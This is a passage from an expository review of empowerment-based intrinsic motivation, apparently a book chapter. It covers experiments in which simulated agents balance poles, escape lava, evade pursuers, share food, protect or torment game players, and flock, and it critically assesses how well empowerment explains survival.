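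An agent that maximizes its average empowerment may also risk death, because death scores zero, the lowest score but a finite one. It will prefer an even chance of death or a state worth 6 bits, which averages 3 bits, to a guaranteed 2 bits. A survival reward has the same weakness, as the earlier choice between twenty certain steps and a chance of endless life showed.

Designers can change what counts as an outcome. One proposal, sustainable empowerment, counts only the states from which the agent could return to where it started. This excludes death, but in the corridor it would exclude every other state too, because the pursuer never retreats. Which outcomes count as different also depends on what the agent can sense. If the prey could sense only its location, dying in cell 2 and dying in cell 3 would be different outcomes. The prey in cell 4 would then have five possible outcomes, or 2.32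 bits of empowerment, and some of that would come from being able to choose where to die.

### Boxes, mazes and falling poles

None of the early experiments had a pursuer. Klyubin and colleagues discuss a predator in their 2005 paper but don't simulate one. They suggest treating all of an agent's actions as having the same effect after it is eaten, which makes its empowerment zero. Their tests measured how empowerment varies across a grid.

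One test added a box to the endless grid and measured empowerment over five steps. A fixed box blocks some paths, so empowerment falls slightly near it, from 5.93 to as low as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, empowerment rises near it to as much as 7.79 bits. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the box makes no difference. In a maze of a hundred squares, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares). The best-connected squares scored highest and the dead ends lowest. An agent that moved toward higher empowerment would therefore avoid dead ends even with nothing chasing it, a habit that would help prey escape.

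In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) then turned to a task with a clear way to fail. A pole is hinged on top of a cart, which the agent can push left or right with a fixed force. The agent looks ten pushes ahead, about 0.6 seconds, and observes only the pole's angle. Control engineers normally reward such a system for keeping the pole upright, but this agent maximised only the empowerment of its next state.

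The agent balanced the pole. If the pole starts at rest, empowerment is highest when the pole is upright and drops abruptly to zero at a critical angle on either side. Past that angle the pole is still falling, but no sequence of pushes can change where it will be at the end of the horizon. The prey at 7 with the pursuer at 5 is in the same situation. Empowerment was highest overall, by 0.07 bits, for leaning poles swinging back towards the vertical. An experimenter could set up these states by hand, but the agent could not reach them.

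Jung and colleagues extended the method to continuous movement, using random samples to approximate the calculation. They tested it on a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it in one go, so it had to swing back and forth to build up speed. The agent looked three actions ahead with five motor settings for each action, which gave 125 possible sequences. It swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced, following nearly the same path as a controller explicitly designed to get there as fast as possible.

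The pendulum is weak evidence about death, because a hanging pendulum can always swing again. The simulated bicycle is a better test. Once it leans more than 12 degrees, it has fallen, and nothing the rider does afterwards has any effect. The empowered rider kept it up for the full 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles and tipping speeds. Many of the falls were physically unavoidable, but the rider avoided at least one other fall when the researchers used more random samples to estimate empowerment. How well the agent avoided falling therefore depended on how accurately it estimated empowerment.

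Their hardest test was a simulated gymnast, a two-part robot that swings from a bar and can drive only its hip joint. Looking five actions ahead, it swung up into a handstand and stayed there. But one of its three actions was a balancing controller that the researchers had designed for the handstand. The controller worked only close to that position, so the agent had to find its own way up but didn't have to work out how to balance.

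Jung and colleagues call these three tasks "survival-type" because the natural goal in each is to avoid states that end the activity. They acknowledge that an empowered agent would fail if someone wanted the pendulum held at a slant. Empowerment worked well on these tasks because the states people usually choose as goals are also the states with the most options.

The designers' choices also affected the result. The simulated physics was deterministic, so without added noise every action sequence would have led to a different state and every state would have had the same maximum score. Too much noise would have blurred all the differences. The researchers set the amount of noise by trial and error and used the shortest horizon that produced the desired behaviour. Motor strength also matters. Salge and colleagues' introduction describes simulations in which a pendulum with a more powerful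 motor stayed hanging down, because it could already reach enough other positions from there.

In another experiment, Jung and colleagues' agent had to learn how the pendulum moved while controlling it. To encourage exploration, the program raised the score of any action whose result the agent couldn't predict, up to the maximum possible empowerment when the agent was completely uncertain. The agent needed only three episodes to settle into balancing. A standard exploring algorithm that was rewarded for balancing needed between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided up the possible positions, although it ended up performing somewhat better. Exploring was safe because the pendulum couldn't die, but under the same rule, an agent that had never seen a cliff would give the highest possible score to stepping off it.

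### Lava in a world of blocks

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) placed an agent in a small three-dimensional world of earth blocks, modelled on the game Minecraft. Something in this world can kill the agent, but the agent can act to protect itself. It can walk, climb one block, and pick up, place or destroy blocks. Twelve actions over a horizon of 15 steps give more than ten thousand trillion possible sequences. The agent tries 1,000 of them at random in an exact simulation of the world, counts the different places where it ends up, and takes the logarithm of that count.

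An agent next to a lava block dies and can't move again. In the first lava experiment, a stream of lava cut the world in two, and the agent started on the smaller side. It usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side without touching the lava. Salge and colleagues point out that the agent avoided dying because death would reduce its influence on the world, "not as a result of an external penalty related to death". They hadn't specified building a bridge as a goal either, but each step towards it raised the agent's empowerment.

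In the second lava experiment, the lava started above ground level and spread every five turns. The agent ignored it at first, since the lava blocked few of the places within reach. As the lava came closer, more of the sampled sequences ended early, the scores fell and the agent responded. Most often it placed a block at lava level and stood on it. In other runs it dug a hole, sealed the top and tunnelled underground, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. Every run started from the same position, so the differences came only from the random sampling.

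No agent died in about 50 trials, which is good evidence that the agent avoided lava reliably, though with so few trials the true death rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. The agent also had perfect knowledge of how lava spreads. Salge and colleagues didn't compare it with an agent given a large penalty for touching lava. They accept that the penalty would probably have kept an agent away from lava too, but argue that such an agent would only avoid lava, whereas theirs also dug caves and built bridges to extend its range.

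Some of the agents on islands had only one block to stand on and did nothing from then on. They were safe but had little empowerment. The agents underground dug themselves more room and recovered much of their empowerment, but going underground had first reduced it sharply. A greedy agent accepts such a drop only when the alternatives look worse or it has already committed itself, so it can miss a better refuge if reaching it means losing empowerment first.

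An earlier experiment in the same world, without lava, showed that the agent values options it never uses. One version of the agent couldn't climb, so it could never get out of a hole it had dug. It usually stayed on the surface, where it could move between nine squares. The places it could reach by digging also raised its score, but only as long as it didn't dig.

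## Empowered players against a pursuer

A pursuer adjusts its course to the prey, whereas lava spreads in the same way whatever the agent does. The formula for empowerment needs no new term to cover this, because it starts from the probability that an action leads to a given observation, and that probability can include the pursuer's response. *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017) models other organisms in this way, as part of the randomness of the agent's surroundings. But the agent then has to assume something about what the others will do.

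### What the agent assumes about others

Suppose a prey can run to a burrow on its left or one on its right, and a pursuer has time to block only one of them. If the pursuer always goes left, the prey dies if it goes left and survives if it goes right. Its choice determines the outcome, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If the pursuer tosses a coin, either choice is fatal half the time, and empowerment falls to 0.5 bits.

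Unpredictable behaviour lowers empowerment only if it makes the results of the prey's own actions harder to tell apart. A harmless animal wandering in the distance makes the prey's future view harder to predict, but the prey's own position still reveals which action it took. The wandering adds the same amount to H(S) and to H(S|A), so their difference doesn't change.

A prey with a wrong model of its pursuer can miscalculate its empowerment. If it expects the coin-tossing pursuer to go left every time, it calculates 1 bit, twice the true figure. The prey can die even when its calculation is correct. If the pursuer actually goes right every time, the prey does have 1 bit, but because it expects the pursuer to go left, it runs to the right-hand burrow and dies there.

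### Three ghosts in a maze

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2014), in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, tested empowerment in a game based on Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They removed the pills and the score, so the player could only move. After each of the player's moves, three ghosts in turn step along the shortest path to the player, choosing at random between equally short paths. Each ghost counts a route that another ghost is already using as eight steps longer, so the ghosts close in from different sides. Without this rule, they follow one another in a chain and are easy to evade.

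The player knows the ghosts' rules and samples four of their possible responses to each move, whereas a later agent had to learn about a predator from the pixels on its screen. The game has no special state for death. A caught player still observes the maze but can no longer move, so it has no empowerment.

The player uses a method called soft-horizon empowerment, which splits the future into an opening of n steps and a continuation of m steps:

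1. List the possible openings and combine each with every possible continuation.
2. Work out where each combined sequence leads after n + m steps, and use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to find the probabilities p that achieve the channel capacity.
3. For each opening, average over its continuations to get a rough forecast of where it could lead. Group the openings whose forecasts overlap. Each group is a strategy.
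4. From each strategy, take the opening whose continuations contribute most to the total empowerment. Its score is Σ p(aⁿ, aᵐ) d(aⁿ, aᵐ), summed over the continuations, where d is the distinctiveness from the algorithm's second step.

A puzzle in which a box blocks the only doorway shows what the grouping does. The researchers limited the player to two strategies of four steps each. In 95 per cent of cases, the chosen opening moves pushed the box either through the doorway or to one side of it. The method treated pushing it left and pushing it right as a single strategy, since both open the way to the next room. In the chase, the researchers allowed only one strategy, so the grouping could make no difference and any improvement had to come from the second horizon.

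The corridor from the earlier example shows how the second horizon helps. The prey is at 4, the pursuer is at 1, and n and m are both 1. The prey can end at 4, 5 or 6 or dead, and the algorithm gives each ending a quarter of the probability, divided equally among the sequences that lead to it. Stepping right opens the only route to 6, one of the two routes to 5 and one of the three routes to 4. It accounts for 46 per cent of the empowerment, against 29 per cent for staying and 25 per cent for stepping left, so the prey runs away. The second horizon still gives credit for being able to die, since two thirds of the score for stepping left comes from sequences that kill the prey, but here the options that keep the prey alive outweigh it.

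Anthony and colleagues measured survival with openings of one to four steps and continuations of zero to four. They played 300 games at each setting, divided equally among three starting positions. With no continuation, the player didn't try to avoid the ghosts and soon died, however long the opening. A one-step continuation visibly improved survival, and each further step improved it again. From the starting position they show in detail, the player needed a combined horizon of three or four steps to survive at all. Longer openings generally helped too, but the gains levelled off. Two-step openings did better than this trend, apparently because of the maze's layout around one starting position.

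The paper gives average survival times only in a chart whose scale ends at 50 steps, and it doesn't compare the empowered player with one rewarded for staying alive. The experiment therefore shows that looking further ahead helps an empowered player survive, but not how close the player comes to the best possible play.

The corridor shows why the player fails without a continuation. With a two-step opening and nothing after it, all four endings contribute the same amount, so dying scores as well as reaching cell 6. The researchers describe this setting as equivalent to standard empowerment. But the greedy rule in the earlier experiments is closer to a one-step opening with a continuation, so the failure in the maze isn't evidence against that rule.

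The player also developed a habit that no one had designed. It often moved back and forth between two cells until a ghost was directly behind it, and then kept the ghost there. It didn't do this when other ghosts were close enough to surround it. A ghost directly behind the player always follows, so the player can predict it exactly and has more control over the future. That control includes being able to step into the ghost and die at any time. A survival reward would give no credit for keeping that option, although it might also favour a predictable ghost.

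In a separate test, the researchers checked that the player responded to predictability and not only to the number of places it could reach. The player stood on a wall between two rooms and could step down into either, but couldn't climb back. In the eastern room, all the controls had a 50 per cent chance of being rotated together, so that a command to go north moved the player south. An empowered player stepped into the western room in all 1,000 runs. A player that only counted reachable squares entered the eastern room in about a quarter of its runs, because the rotated controls didn't reduce the count.

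### Competing for food

Other agents can also threaten an agent without chasing it. In *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* (2014), Guckelsberger and Polani simulated three agents that share one food supply. The supply holds at most 12 units and grows at a steady rate. On its turn, each agent either eats two units or waits. An agent is satisfied after eating, becomes needy if it then waits a turn, and dies if it waits a second turn in a row. Together, the three agents use 6 units a round if they all eat every turn, and 3 on average if they each alternate between eating and waiting.

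Each agent observes its own condition and the food level, but not the other agents. It takes the action with the highest expected empowerment, which depends on how it expects the others to affect the food supply. The researchers compared a greedy assumption, that the others eat on every turn, with a parsimonious one, that they eat or wait with equal probability. The agents slowly corrected these assumptions when the food level differed from their predictions.

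The assumption changed how much control the agents had and how they used it. Scarcity runs from 0, where there is enough for everyone to eat on every turn, to 1, where the agents can't survive a single step. With no scarcity and greedy peers, an agent had more reachable outcomes when the food level was low, so it kept eating and drove the level down. Guckelsberger and Polani call this risk-seeking, because a small prediction error could leave the agent without food. At a scarcity of 0.25, the agent instead sought higher food levels.

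At a scarcity of 0.75, an agent that expected greedy peers often calculated zero empowerment while still alive. Death also has zero empowerment, so the agent had no reason to prefer living. With a horizon of one step and fewer than 7 units of food, it could choose to wait and die. A six-step horizon caused the same failure in the corridor.

Assuming that peers were parsimonious generally lowered the agents' empowerment, because such peers are less predictable under this model. But under severe scarcity, empowerment declined smoothly instead of vanishing, and the remaining differences were enough to guide the agents to better decisions. With horizons longer than three steps, they began saving food immediately. Under slight scarcity, they ate when food was plentiful and saved it when the level fell below a threshold.

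Guckelsberger and Polani measured survival in 21,600 simulations of eight rounds each. By the end, survival rates were almost the same whether agents assumed their peers were greedy or parsimonious. After four rounds, however, many more of the agents that assumed parsimonious peers were still alive at critical levels of scarcity, so the assumption mostly delayed deaths. Agents that expected others to save food also saved it themselves, which helped make the expectation correct. The comparison doesn't show how a single agent would do if it expected restraint from peers that were actually greedy.

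### Protecting another agent

An agent can also act on another agent's empowerment as well as its own. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used this to build a companion for a human player in a simple dungeon game. An NPC, or non-player character, is a game character that the software controls. The companion takes the action a with the highest value of

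w₁ · E_own + w₂ · E_player + w₃ · E_transfer,

where each E is the average empowerment expected after a, and the weights w set how much each counts. E_own and E_player are the usual empowerment of the companion and the player. Transfer empowerment, E_transfer, is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to the player's later observations. It keeps the companion where it can affect the player. In the main version, the weights were 0.2 for the companion's own empowerment, 0.5 for the player's and 0.3 for transfer.

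Each part of the objective visibly affected the companion's behavior. A companion maximizing only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of a room, where it has the most freedom to move. With transfer empowerment, it followed the player through a narrow corridor. Including the player's empowerment kept the companion out of the player's way and led it to shoot an enemy that was about to kill the player. It shot the enemy for any positive weight on the player's empowerment, even if the enemy was no threat to the companion.

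At first, the companion protected the player only if its horizon was longer than the player's remaining health. In many games, a character with one health point left can do everything a healthy one can, so injury doesn't reduce its empowerment until death is within the horizon. The researchers therefore made actions less reliable as health fell. An action works with probability equal to current health divided by maximum health, and otherwise the character stays as it was. On open ground, a character that can move in four directions or stay put has 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment at full health and 1 bit at half health.

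This change made the companion respond to injuries early, but it weakens the claim that the protection was emergent, because health now affects the score directly and so works as a proxy for survival. Guckelsberger and colleagues regard the rule as a shortcut that a long enough horizon would make unnecessary.

The companion also assumed that the player was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else, so it sometimes fled from the person it was supposed to help. The researchers added a trust rule that makes the companion ignore any player action likely to reduce its empowerment to zero. The companion still has to account for the enemies, whose behaviour it can predict because they always chase or shoot the nearest character on the other side.

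An agent that takes another agent's empowerment into account may put it ahead of its own survival. In one scene, enemies threatened both characters, but the player had enough health to survive a shot. The companion first escaped its own attacker, letting the player be shot, and then returned to kill the player's attacker. When the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player. Both outcomes follow from the weights given to each character's empowerment. The researchers saw this behaviour in a few scenes designed to produce it and didn't measure survival rates. A proposal for designing machines that keep people empowered also rests on the idea of acting to preserve someone else's options.

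### A pursuer with the opposite aim

Making the weight on the player's empowerment negative turns the companion into an enemy. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) gave a character weights of 0.5 for its own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer, with a horizon of three steps. They controlled the player themselves.

In an arena divided by a wall with a narrow gap at each end, this character stayed in its own half and shot the player only if the player came in, because passing through a gap would have reduced its freedom to move. The researchers then kept the same objective but changed its weights. They set the weight on the player's empowerment to −1, which made reducing it a higher priority, and nearly removed the weight on the character's own empowerment. The character then came through a gap and hunted the player. With the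 original weights, it dodged and kept its distance if the player could shoot back.

On a platform surrounded by lava, the character pushed the player in and blocked every route back. When the researchers gave it the ability to heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but healed them just before death, leaving them too little health to get out. Keeping the player alive gave the character something to control, which raised its own empowerment, while the player's empowerment stayed low. With a smaller weight on its own empowerment, the character let the player die, which brings the player's empowerment to its minimum.

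The agent also protected itself. If it could fly and the player could attack only at close range, it escaped over the lava and returned to shoot once the player turned away. When its health was low, it fought the player for a square that restored health. In another scene, it could fire turrets at the player from a distance. With full health, it eventually left the turret controls to attack directly, but with half its health it stayed at the controls and kept firing. These responses depended partly on the rule that makes injured characters less effective.

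Guckelsberger and colleagues describe the behaviour they observed but give no survival rates for either side. The pursuer's model of the player unrealistically treated every action as equally likely, so it didn't account for the player fleeing or defending itself. The researchers suggest modelling the player as another agent that maximises empowerment, but they didn't test this. Their experiments show that empowerment can drive a pursuer, but not what happens when the evader also maximises empowerment.

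### Groups that keep their options open

Prey with a survival reward can form flocks, but agents can also flock without a predator or any reward for staying together. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) gave each agent a simple retina that registers the others around it. An agent considers its possible movements over a fixed number of steps and counts the different views they could lead to. It then makes the move that keeps the most views available. Charlesworth and Turner call this future state maximisation. If each movement has only one possible result, the logarithm of the number of views is the agent's empowerment over what it sees.

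The agents stayed together, headed in the same direction and avoided collisions. A rough explanation is that an agent alone in empty space sees nothing no matter how it moves, while an agent near others can change its view by turning or changing speed. If the others move off in one direction, the agent has to go with them to keep those views available.

No agent in this model can die, so we can only infer that flocking would protect them. Olson and colleagues' evolved prey swarmed only if a crowd confused the predator, which suggests that flocking may not always protect prey. Agents that flock to keep many views available would not scatter just because crowding offered no protection.

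The agents also need to predict how their neighbours will move. *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023) describes a related model in which each agent predicts everyone's position using a simplifying assumption about how the others move. Each agent maximises the entropy of the views along its possible paths, which depends on how often each view occurs as well as the number of different views. The agents adopted several distinct patterns of movement, so a preference for varied views doesn't always produce the same kind of group.

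Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, calculate empowerment for many agents that act at once. They treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and the others' actions as interference. To make the calculation manageable, they approximate the effects of small actions as linear and the noise as Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. With one action and one observed quantity, empowerment in bits is then

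E = ½ log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference)).

With a signal strength of 15 and a noise strength of 1, an agent acting alone has 2 bits of empowerment. Interference of strength 4 from another agent reduces this to 1 bit. Signal strength depends on how strongly an agent can act and how much its actions affect what it observes.

Each agent has a limited amount of power to distribute among its possible actions. The calculation finds the best distribution for one agent while holding the others fixed, then does the same for the next, and repeats until the distributions stop changing, at which point they form a Nash equilibrium. The method suits agents that interfere with each other, but probably works less well for a chase, because the prey would treat the pursuer's actions as noise even if it could predict them.

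In the first experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent could turn only its own pendulum. If one agent was much stronger, it usually held its own pendulum upright and prevented the weaker agent from moving freely. If they had similar strength, both could get their pendulums upright. When the researchers made one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other got its pendulum upright in many cases where it couldn't have done so alone. The agents could not die, so the experiment shows how they compete for control but doesn't measure survival.

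The second experiment used 125 agents that moved at constant speed and had a built-in tendency to line up with their neighbours. With this tendency alone, they all ended up heading the same way, and each lost control over its direction. When each agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, the group split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

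The result differs from Charlesworth and Turner's single flock, although both objectives reward an agent for keeping many futures available. Shah and colleagues attribute much of the difference to what the agents observe. Their agents measured empowerment over their own heading, which neighbours tend to restrict, while Charlesworth and Turner's agents, which had retinas, needed neighbours to have anything to see. When Shah and colleagues had a group of 100 maximise the empowerment of a single leader, the other agents lined up with each other and the leader travelled against them.

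## Learning empowerment from experience

Most of the empowered agents described so far could use an exact simulation of their world. An agent that has to learn from experience doesn't know the probabilities that the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs. Even with those probabilities, the algorithm would fail in a large world, because it works through every outcome of every action sequence.

In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) report that the computation needed to calculate empowerment grows in proportion to N^K × S², for N actions, a horizon of K steps and S states. With five actions, five steps and a grid of 400 squares, this product is about 500 million, which a computer handles easily. Adding four identical boxes that the agent can push around raises the number of states to about 400 billion. If the agent instead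 sees its world as a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, a number with 121 digits.

### Guessing the actions from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende avoid this calculation by working backwards from the outcome. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the uncertainty about the actions that the outcome removes:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s).

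The first term is easy to calculate, because the agent itself sets the probabilities of its action sequences. The second is the doubt that remains about the actions once the outcome s′ is known. It depends on p(a | s′, s), the true probability that sequence a was the one that led from s to s′, which the agent doesn't know. A neural network called the decoder supplies a guess, q(a | s′, s). On average, no guess can give the actual sequence a higher log probability than the true distribution does, so

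E[log₂ q(a | s′, s)] ≤ E[log₂ p(a | s′, s)] = −H(A | S′, s).

Adding H(A | s) to both sides gives

H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(a | s′, s)] ≤ I(A; S′ | s).

This is the variational lower bound, which David Barber and Felix Agakov derived. The better the decoder guesses, the closer the left-hand side comes to the true information. The agent can estimate the bound without knowing the transition probabilities, by acting, seeing what happens and checking how well the decoder recovers its actions.

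On the jolting table, the agent lays the coin heads or tails with equal probability, and the table flips it one time in ten. A decoder that assigns 90 per cent probability to the side showing is correct, so its bound equals the true value, 0.53 bits. An overconfident decoder that assigns 99 per cent gives a bound of 0.32 bits, and one that assigns 50 per cent to each side gives a bound of zero.

Like the exact formula, the approximation gives a dead agent no positive empowerment. Every action sequence leads to the same observation, so the best decoder can only repeat the probabilities the agent started with, and the bound is zero. A worse decoder makes it negative. This holds for averages over fresh experience, but a decoder that has memorised its training data can produce a positive estimate on that data even when the observations carry no information about the actions.

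The bound still has to be maximised over how the agent chooses sequences. For a given decoder, the best choice gives more probability to the sequences the decoder recovers most reliably. In a world without chance, the empowerment of s is then the logarithm of the sum of q over all sequences. For the prey at cell 4 of the corridor, with the pursuer at 1, one sequence leads to cell 6, two lead to 5, three lead to 4 and three are fatal. A good decoder gives the first a probability of 1, the next two a half each and the other six a third each. These probabilities add up to 4, so the empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which matches the earlier result from counting endings.

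### Lava and a predator

In Mohamed and Rezende's program, one network condenses the image on the screen and a second proposes sequences of five actions. The agent carries out a sequence, and the decoder learns to predict the agent's actions one at a time from the first and last images. Another network learns to output the empowerment of any state directly. For each real move, the agent picks the available action that it expects to lead to the highest empowerment, the same greedy rule as in the earlier experiments.

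The researchers checked their estimates against the exact algorithm in small, static worlds. Both methods put the highest empowerment in the same places, such as the centre of a room or the area near a door. In a world of two rooms, the exact values accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the estimates.

They then put the agent in a maze where lava flows from a source at the bottom and eventually fills every passage. The agent can stay put, move in four directions or place a block in any of them, and it can protect itself only by walling off the entrance to a corridor. It did so without any reward for building or for avoiding lava. In a second test, an agent in a single corridor also built a wall in time. Salge and colleagues' agents had already managed to stop lava, but they used an exact simulation of how it spreads, whereas this agent had learnt from images.

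The predator scenario uses a physics simulation in which a predator sphere follows a prey sphere as both roll across a surface with friction. The state consists of the position, velocity and angular momentum of both spheres, and an action is a push in any direction. Empowerment was highest in regions away from the predator, and the prey learnt to escape.

The paper supports these results with pictures of individual runs and links to videos. It doesn't report a capture rate, the number of runs or survival times, and it doesn't compare the prey with one that moves at random or is penalized for being caught. The scenarios show that an agent can learn to protect itself in this way, but not how often it succeeds.

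Capture isn't an absorbing state here either. Lava resets the agent, and a caught prey reappears at a random place. The prospect of capture still lowers the prey's empowerment, because a random new position hides which actions it took. But the prey regains control as soon as it reappears. Under the greedy rule, a cornered prey should even let itself be caught if it has less empowerment than it would at a typical random position. Mohamed and Rezende don't report this happening, but their chase tests whether an agent avoids an interruption, which is a weaker test than whether it avoids death.

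Ji and colleagues, whose agents learnt to dodge zombies in the game Crafter, later tried the method with poor results. They found no public code, so they rebuilt it from the paper. On a simulated four-legged robot, its estimates were unstable and the robot barely moved. On a pendulum, it failed to identify the upright position as the one with the highest empowerment. Both tests involved continuous movement, which suits the method less well than a grid, and the reconstruction may have missed details that made the original work.

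### Skills as probes

Mohamed and Rezende's agent, like earlier agents, measures empowerment over sequences of actions fixed in advance. Ji and colleagues instead measure it over skills, which are complete policies that can respond to what happens. One network carries out all the skills, and a string of numbers, z, selects which one it uses.

The difference matters in a chase. In the earlier example, a pursuer tosses a coin to decide which of the prey's two burrows to block. If the prey must fix its actions in advance, it has 0.5 bits of empowerment. If it can wait to see which way the pursuer goes, going to the other burrow always saves it and following the pursuer always kills it. These two skills give it 1 bit of empowerment, although the pursuer is as unpredictable as before.

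*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that researchers often confuse. Effective empowerment is how much information the choice among a particular set of skills gives about future states, starting from a given state. Potential empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all possible sets of skills, so it depends only on the state. For a hiker, a mountain summit has high potential empowerment because many trails start there, but effective empowerment depends on the hiker taking recognisably different trails down. A method that only learns skills does not seek out states with high potential empowerment, such as the summit.

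Ji and colleagues' method, Skills Estimate Empowerment, therefore trains two policies. The potential policy looks for states with high empowerment, and the skill policy measures how much empowerment they have. In Crafter, training repeats these steps:

1. Run the potential policy for 100 steps from the start of the game. The state it reaches is s₀.
2. Draw a skill z at random and follow it for up to 900 further steps.
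3. Copy s₀, run fresh random skills from the copies, and train a classifier to tell from s₀ and a later state which skill the agent was following.
4. Reward the skill policy at each step with log₂ [q(z | s₀, s′) / p(z)], where q is the classifier's probability for the true skill and p is its probability before anyone saw the outcome.
5. Estimate the empowerment of a state by averaging the reward that eight random skills can expect from it.
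6. Reward the potential policy with this estimate.

With four equally likely skills, the reward in step 4 is 2 bits if the classifier is certain of the right one, zero if it has learnt nothing and negative if it favours a wrong one. The classifier does the decoder's job, so the same bound applies:

average skill reward ≤ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) ≤ potential empowerment of s₀,

where S₊ is the later state. The first gap closes as the classifier improves and the second as the skills do. Ji and colleagues prove that alternating between a perfect classifier and better skills never reduces the information, but they note that real networks don't meet the proof's conditions.

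The later state comes from a random moment that is on average 20 steps ahead in Crafter. This removes the sharp cutoff that made a six-step horizon useless in the corridor. Some observations now come from before the prey's death, so a position that allows a longer or more varied life can still score higher.

The estimate also depends on the agent's own ability. A meadow full of zombies may offer many options to a skilled fighter, but it scores low for an agent whose skills all end in death there. This should make a beginner cautious around enemies it has already met, but not around dangers it has never experienced.

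### Achievements and survival in Crafter

The researchers used Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter. The player chooses among 17 actions and sees only part of its surroundings, described by 1,345 numbers. The game lists 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe, sleeping or defeating an enemy. The agents received no reward for these achievements, so the researchers could use them as a separate measure of progress.

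After about a billion steps, the agents unlocked seven or eight achievements per game, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agent with an intrinsic reward after the same amount of training. The new result is an average over five training runs, each tested in 128 random worlds, so it is much firmer evidence than the pictures of lava. However, the comparison somewhat favors these agents, because the copies in step 3 used another 0.9 simulated steps for every step counted, which brings the total to almost two billion.

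Some of the score also probably comes from a push to explore that isn't part of empowerment itself, though it is unclear how much. The classifier gives each skill a raw score, and the reward in step 4 requires subtracting a term that turns these scores into probabilities. That term discourages exploration, so Ji and colleagues left it out for the first 600 million steps and phased it in until 1.6 billion. At a billion steps it had only 40 per cent of its full weight, so the agents were not yet maximising a valid lower bound. Agents trained entirely without the term unlocked more than nine achievements, while those trained with it throughout unlocked far fewer. Another version scored well on achievements even though its estimated empowerment collapsed.

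The missing term also affects survival. Without it, scores can fall below zero, the value for a dead agent, which true empowerment never does. If rewards were mostly negative, the agent would do better by ending the game. This may rarely happen in practice, since skills are trained to make their scores positive, but for much of the training death was not guaranteed to be the worst outcome.

The paper reports no death counts or survival times, even in its appendices, which contain training settings, learning curves and further examples of building. It also gives no figures for the comparison agent that earned one point per step alive. The claim that the two agents behaved differently is plausible, but the paper doesn't show which lived longer.

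Having two policies also makes the agent's behaviour harder to interpret. In one illustrated game, the potential policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a sword, but the agent defeated an enemy only later, while following a skill. The skill policy is rewarded for being recognisable, not for reaching states with many options, so this win doesn't show that the agent was protecting its empowerment. It may have fought because a dead player can't continue a recognisable course of action.

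Early in training, the agents also enclosed themselves in "houses" made of plants and crafting tables. Ji and colleagues interpret these as shelters against the enemies that appear at night, and show examples of placed tiles from all five training runs. But placing a table uses wood and planting uses a sapling, so both change the player's inventory, which the classifier uses to identify skills. An agent that scattered tables and plants to signal its skill might sometimes wall itself in by accident. The paper doesn't report whether the houses appeared more often at night or near enemies, which would help to separate the two explanations.

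### Which variables count

The classifier takes only twelve numbers describing the player's inventory as input. The policies receive the full observation, including enemies and the player's health, so the agent can react to a zombie, but its empowerment is measured only over the inventory.

Ji and colleagues left health out, even though the agent should stay alive, because including it would increase an agent's empowerment for being able to get itself hurt. Suppose a player can bring about four different inventories and can also choose whether to end up healthy or injured. It has 2 bits of empowerment measured over the inventory alone. Including health doubles the possible outcomes to eight and raises empowerment to 3 bits, and the additional bit comes from the player's ability to injure itself. The same problem arises when death counts as an outcome, except that an agent can be injured many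 times.

Excluding health from the reward makes the survival result more convincing in one respect, because no health measure can act as a hidden bonus for living. Death still ends all control over the inventory, and the usual argument for avoiding death doesn't depend on what the inventory contains.

But the inventory gives the agent less reason to look after itself in the meantime. As Guckelsberger and colleagues found with their companion, an injury may not lower the score until death is within the horizon. An inventory that takes a long time to fill may also favour a long life more than other variables would. Measuring empowerment over position, for example, would reward the player for being able to run in many directions, which it can do within seconds of starting. Ji and colleagues didn't test other variables in Crafter, so we don't know how much the choice of inventory contributed.

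Measuring empowerment over the inventory favoured the agents on the achievement count, since many achievements consist of collecting or making something that appears there. The choice of variables also had a large effect in a different environment, where a simulated four-legged robot shares an arena with a ball. When empowerment was measured over all 42 variables, including the robot's joints and position, the robot walked to the middle of the arena, where it had room to go in any direction. It walked to the ball instead when only the ball's position counted, and its skills kicked the ball in different directions. The robot could not die in either version, but the result suggests that "empowered agents survive" is incomplete without saying what they have power over.

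If a player dies carrying three logs and a sword, the classifier can still identify from that inventory which skill the player was following. Death stops the skill's reward only because it ends the episode. If the game kept running with the inventory frozen, the reward could continue. The potential policy doesn't have this weakness, because it scores a state by what new skills could do from there, and no skill can do anything from a dead state.

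### High information with little control

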